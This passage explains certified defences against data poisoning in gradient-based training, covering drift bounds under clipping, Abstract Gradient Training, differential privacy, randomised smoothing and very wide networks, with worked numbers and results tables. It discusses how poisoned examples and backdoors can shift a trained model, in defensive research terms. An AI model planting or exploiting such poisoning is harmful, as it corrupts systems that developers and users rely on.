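Suppose a developer trains the same network twice, with the same starting parameters and order of examples. In the second run, an attacker has replaced r of the b examples in every batch. The developer clips each example's gradient to a maximum length of C. Let η be the learning rate and d_t the distance between the two runs' parameters after t steps.

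Replacing one example can change the average gradient by at most 2C/b. This happens when the original and the replacement both have gradients of length C that point in opposite directions. In a single step, the poison can therefore push the runs apart by at most

s = 2ηrC / b.

Once the parameters differ, the clean examples also produce different gradients in the two runs. The shape of the loss determines whether these gradients bring the runs back together or drive them further apart.

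If the loss is strongly convex, it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, with a curvature of at least some μ > 0. A logistic classifier with a penalty on large weights has a loss of this kind. Clean examples then pull both runs towards the same minimum. If the learning rate is small enough and clipping affects only poisoned examples, the distance obeys

d_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ημ) d_t + s.

The pull grows with the distance until it balances the push, so the distance never exceeds

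s / (ημ) = 2rC / (bμ),

however long training lasts.

The loss of a deep network has no such simple shape. A common weaker assumption is that it is smooth, which means that moving the parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. The worst case is a loss with a ridge between the two runs, so that clean examples push them further apart on either side. The bound becomes

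d_{t+1} ≤ (1 + ηL) d_t + s,

which after T steps gives

d_T ≤ s × ((1 + ηL)^T − 1) / (ηL).

If ηL is 0.01, any existing distance can grow by a factor of 1.01 at each step, which compounds to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. The table uses invented values: one poisoned example in each batch of 1,000, with η = 0.01, C = 1, L = 1 and μ = 0.1.

| Training steps | Bound for a strongly convex loss | Bound for a smooth loss | Most that any two clipped runs can differ |
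|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0019 | 0.0034 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.0079 | 0.29 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 42 | 20 |

The limit in the last column follows from clipping alone, because neither run can move by more than ηC in one step. By 1,000 steps, the bound for a smooth loss exceeds this limit, so the guarantee for one poisoned example per batch is no stronger than the guarantee for replacing the entire training set.

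The growth factor of 21,000 is a loose upper bound, and nobody has observed a poisoned network drifting that far. Drift would reach the bound only if, at every step, the loss curved downwards as steeply as possible between the two runs and the poison pushed in the worst direction. Distance between parameters is also a poor guide to behaviour, because two networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions. The calculation shows why a general proof of this kind fails, but it isn't evidence that real networks are fragile.

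### Abstract Gradient Training

A proof can be tighter if it uses the actual network and data instead of a single worst-case constant. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a method, called Abstract Gradient Training. For each parameter, it tracks a lower and an upper bound that enclose every value the parameter could have reached under any allowed poisoning.

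Before training, both limits equal the parameter's starting value. At each step, a program calculates the range of gradients each example could produce, given the current limits. It then works out the lowest and highest possible average for the batch when up to n examples are poisoned. If the attacker can replace examples with anything, the developer must clip every entry of each gradient to lie between −κ and κ. The highest possible average for one parameter is then

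(U + nκ) / b,

where U is the sum of the b − n largest upper limits on the examples' gradients. A similar formula gives the lowest average. The program uses the two averages to move the parameter's limits, and repeats this until training ends.

To certify a prediction, the program runs the input through the network with these ranges in place of single numbers. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed poisoning could have changed the prediction. The developer needs only one model and can use an existing training procedure with clipping added. The guarantee assumes that the attacker can't change the starting parameters, the order of the data or settings such as the learning rate.

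The ranges calculated by interval arithmetic tend to widen with every step, even when training brings the possible parameter values closer together. Suppose a parameter lies between 0.9 and 1.1, its gradient equals its own value, and the learning rate is 0.1. One step multiplies the parameter by 0.9, so the true range becomes 0.81 to 0.99. Interval arithmetic treats the parameter and its gradient as independent, so it subtracts the largest possible update from the smallest parameter value and the smallest update from the largest value. This gives 0.79 to 1.01. The true range narrows from 0.20 to 0.18, while the calculated range widens to 0.22, even though the loss is strongly convex.

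Sosnin and colleagues explain that the bounds are also loose because the method assumes the attacker picks the worst n examples separately for every parameter, although a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them. They found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Guarantees were weaker for wider and deeper networks and for tasks with many classes.

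They tested the method on small networks, or on the last layers of somewhat larger ones.

| Task | What the developer trains | Poison allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting household electricity use | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | Small changes to as many as 10,000 examples, the whole dataset | A limit on the error that is still informative |
| Telling normal from abnormal retinal scans | The final dense layer of a network with two convolutional layers and 100 dense units | Wrong labels on up to 600 of the 6,000 scans in a batch | Certified accuracy falls to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning at about 600 wrong labels |
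| Predicting a car's steering angle | The last layers, with 100, 50 and 10 neurons | Small errors in up to 300 steering angles | A limit on the error that loosens quickly as the allowed errors grow |

In the retinal test, fine-tuning was provably beneficial as long as fewer than about 600 scans in each batch had wrong labels. That limit is high compared with most certificates, but it holds only if the attacker hasn't touched the pretrained network. When the attacker could change the images instead of the labels, altering about 500 of them by more than 0.02 brought the certified accuracy below the level before fine-tuning.

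A limit on poisoned examples per batch also gives the whole training set less protection than it appears to. Sosnin and colleagues explain in the 2025 version of their work that all the poisoned examples might fall in the same batch. Unless the developer can assume that the poison is spread evenly, a guarantee for the whole training set covers only as many poisoned examples as the method allows in one batch.

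On MNIST with some labels changed, Abstract Gradient Training computed its bounds in a few seconds, while Sosnin and colleagues say an ensemble with 3,000 voters takes about 20 hours. But the ensemble's certificates were stronger in every test. For this comparison, the researchers first reduced each image to 32 features, which is safe only if nobody has altered the images.

The 2025 version also replaces the interval arithmetic with exact optimisation, which tracks how the parameters depend on one another throughout training. Sosnin and colleagues tried it on a model with ten parameters and 128 training examples, one of which might have the wrong label. The combined width of the parameter ranges fell from 339.7 to 15.3, and for every parameter some wrong label produced the highest or lowest value in its range. The calculation took 54 minutes instead of about two seconds. Problems of this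 type can take exponentially longer as they grow, so the exact method is impractical for large networks. It also cannot exactly represent cross-entropy, the loss that developers normally use for classifiers and language models.

### Differential privacy and random noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can influence a result. Developers usually achieve it by clipping the gradient of each example and adding random noise during training. In the simplest version, for any two training sets A and B that differ in one example, and any set S of possible outcomes,

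P(outcome in S after training on A) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S after training on B).

A smaller ε means stronger privacy but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. The practical version defined by Sosnin and colleagues adds a small probability of failure, δ, to the right-hand side.

This gives some protection against poisoning because the definition treats a poisoned example like any other. If an attacker changes r examples, a developer can apply the inequality r times, changing one example at a time. With δ equal to zero, the factors multiply to

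e^(rε).

Suppose a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of showing some harmful behaviour, and ε is 1. With one poisoned example, the chance is at most 2.7%, and with four it is at most 55%. With five, the limit is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. With 250, the guarantee allows the chance to grow by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁰⁸. To keep that factor at 2, the developer would need an ε below 0.003, which would take an enormous amount of noise. An attack may still fail when the limit is useless, and the noise may still weaken real poison, but the privacy guarantee can't prove that either will happen.

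The consensus that Rosenfeld and colleagues took over randomly flipped labels is one case of randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing can also add noise to the training examples themselves. An attacker's changes can't overturn a clear consensus if they are small compared with the noise.

The guarantee is weak because the proof measures the attacker's changes over the entire training set. Levine and Feizi report that when Weber and colleagues applied smoothing to 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, the largest certificate covered a total change of two pixels and no changes to labels. Each model also had to train on a noisy version of the whole dataset. With deep networks, the developer can train only a limited number of models, so the certificate has some chance of being wrong.

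Smoothing only the labels makes the problem easier. But on all ten MNIST digits, Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear method classified fewer than 60% of clean test images correctly and, according to Levine and Feizi, could not certify most of them against 200 label changes. Levine and Feizi's own label-only ensemble reached 93.9% accuracy and a median certified radius of 645 label changes.

### Very wide networks

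Another possible route is to replace the deep network with a simpler learner that approximates it. With suitable starting parameters and learning rate, each parameter moves less during training as the layers become wider. In the limit of infinite width, called the neural tangent kernel regime, the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. Adding a penalty on large weights can make this linear model's loss strongly convex, so the distance between a clean and a poisoned run stays bounded.

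To apply a certificate for this limit to a network of ordinary width, the developer would also have to prove that the network stays close enough to the linear model, even on poisoned data. A more basic problem is that the certificate assumes fixed features, while networks in practical use learn theirs during training. In Seddik and Seddik's experiments, feature learning let a backdoor work with a weaker trigger, and the certificate leaves out that part of the risk. For ordinary networks, Sosnin and colleagues found that their interval bounds became looser as the layers got wider.

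### Methods of proof and kinds of model

The difference between a vote among simple learners and a single deep network lies partly in the method of proof, so comparing them may seem unfair. Deep networks can also be combined in a vote, and a single simple learner can be hard to certify. Drews and colleagues' more precise proof was already very slow for some decision trees of depth three, and a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier.

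A certificate is easy to calculate when each training example can affect only a small, known part of the prediction, such as one vote in a nearest-neighbour classifier or one model in an ensemble. Ordinary gradient descent lets each example affect every parameter, which makes certification hard even for a model with ten parameters.

In the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the number n depends on the task and on the best learner for it, so replacing a deep network with a decision tree would not raise the limit for recognising photographs. A tree would probably need far more examples to reach the same accuracy, if it could reach it at all. Deep networks have weaker certificates partly because people use them for tasks that need a lot of data, so the training set is large enough to train only a few accurate voters.

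Developers can get around this by training one deep network on data they trust, then training many simple classifiers on its features and combining their predictions by vote. Levine and Feizi did this on CIFAR-10 with an ensemble that certifies only against changed labels. But when a task needs a large pretrained model, that model has usually learned its features from web data, which the certificate doesn't cover.
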